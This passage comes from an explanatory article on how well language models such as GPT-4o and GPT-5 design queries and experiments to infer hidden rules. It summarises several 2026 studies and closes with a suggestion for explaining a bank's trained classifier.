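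Reasoning between queries usually helped. Letting GPT-4o analyse the data freely every five queries raised its score on the list programs from 43.4 to 50.8. Requiring it to write its current hypothesis as a Python program instead lowered the score to 19.2. If the final explanation should be code, it may be better to ask for it only after the probing is finished. The black boxes had no noise, however, and another version of GPT-4o graded the descriptions of the programs and string rules.

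### Results with newer models

These results predate the current generation of models, and newer experiments show progress that depends heavily on the task. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), participants had to work out which objects mattered and by what rule. OpenAI's GPT-5 was perfect or nearly perfect when any one of the right objects satisfied the rule. AND rules, which require several objects at once, are harder. On those rules, people who ran their own tests identified the objects with an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.45 for people who only watched. People who proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's tests scored 0.12, so choosing tests helps only if people see the results of the tests they chose.

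*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested ten language-model agents on planning experiments. The stronger ones outperformed both a standard adaptive search and a design that spreads its points evenly. But they seemed better at recognising plausible hypotheses than at deriving predictions that would distinguish between them. That is a serious weakness for a prober, which needs queries on which the remaining hypotheses disagree.

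Other results are less favourable. *OdysseyArena* (2026) tested more than 15 models on tasks that require them to explore and work out hidden rules, and even the strongest commercial models performed far below human level. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 could make a limited number of interventions, but the extra data didn't reliably help them on the hardest levels. With only eight runs per comparison, that experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

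The most informative query can be a bad choice for a language model. *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning* (2026) describes a learner in which a language model proposes programs as hypotheses and each answer eliminates those that don't fit. A very informative query can eliminate so many that the model has to propose replacements, which may not be good. People often avoid this problem by testing cases that they expect to fit their current hypothesis. But an investigator who wants critical pairs can't rely on such tests, because every pair needs an answer from each side of the boundary.

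None of these tests involved explaining a trained classifier such as the bank's. For that task, it seems sensible to use the language model to generate hypotheses and realistic variations of a text, and ordinary software to run the sweeps, repeated queries and bisection. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) divides the work similarly. Its language model only proposes structures for the system under study, and a statistical method chooses the experiments.
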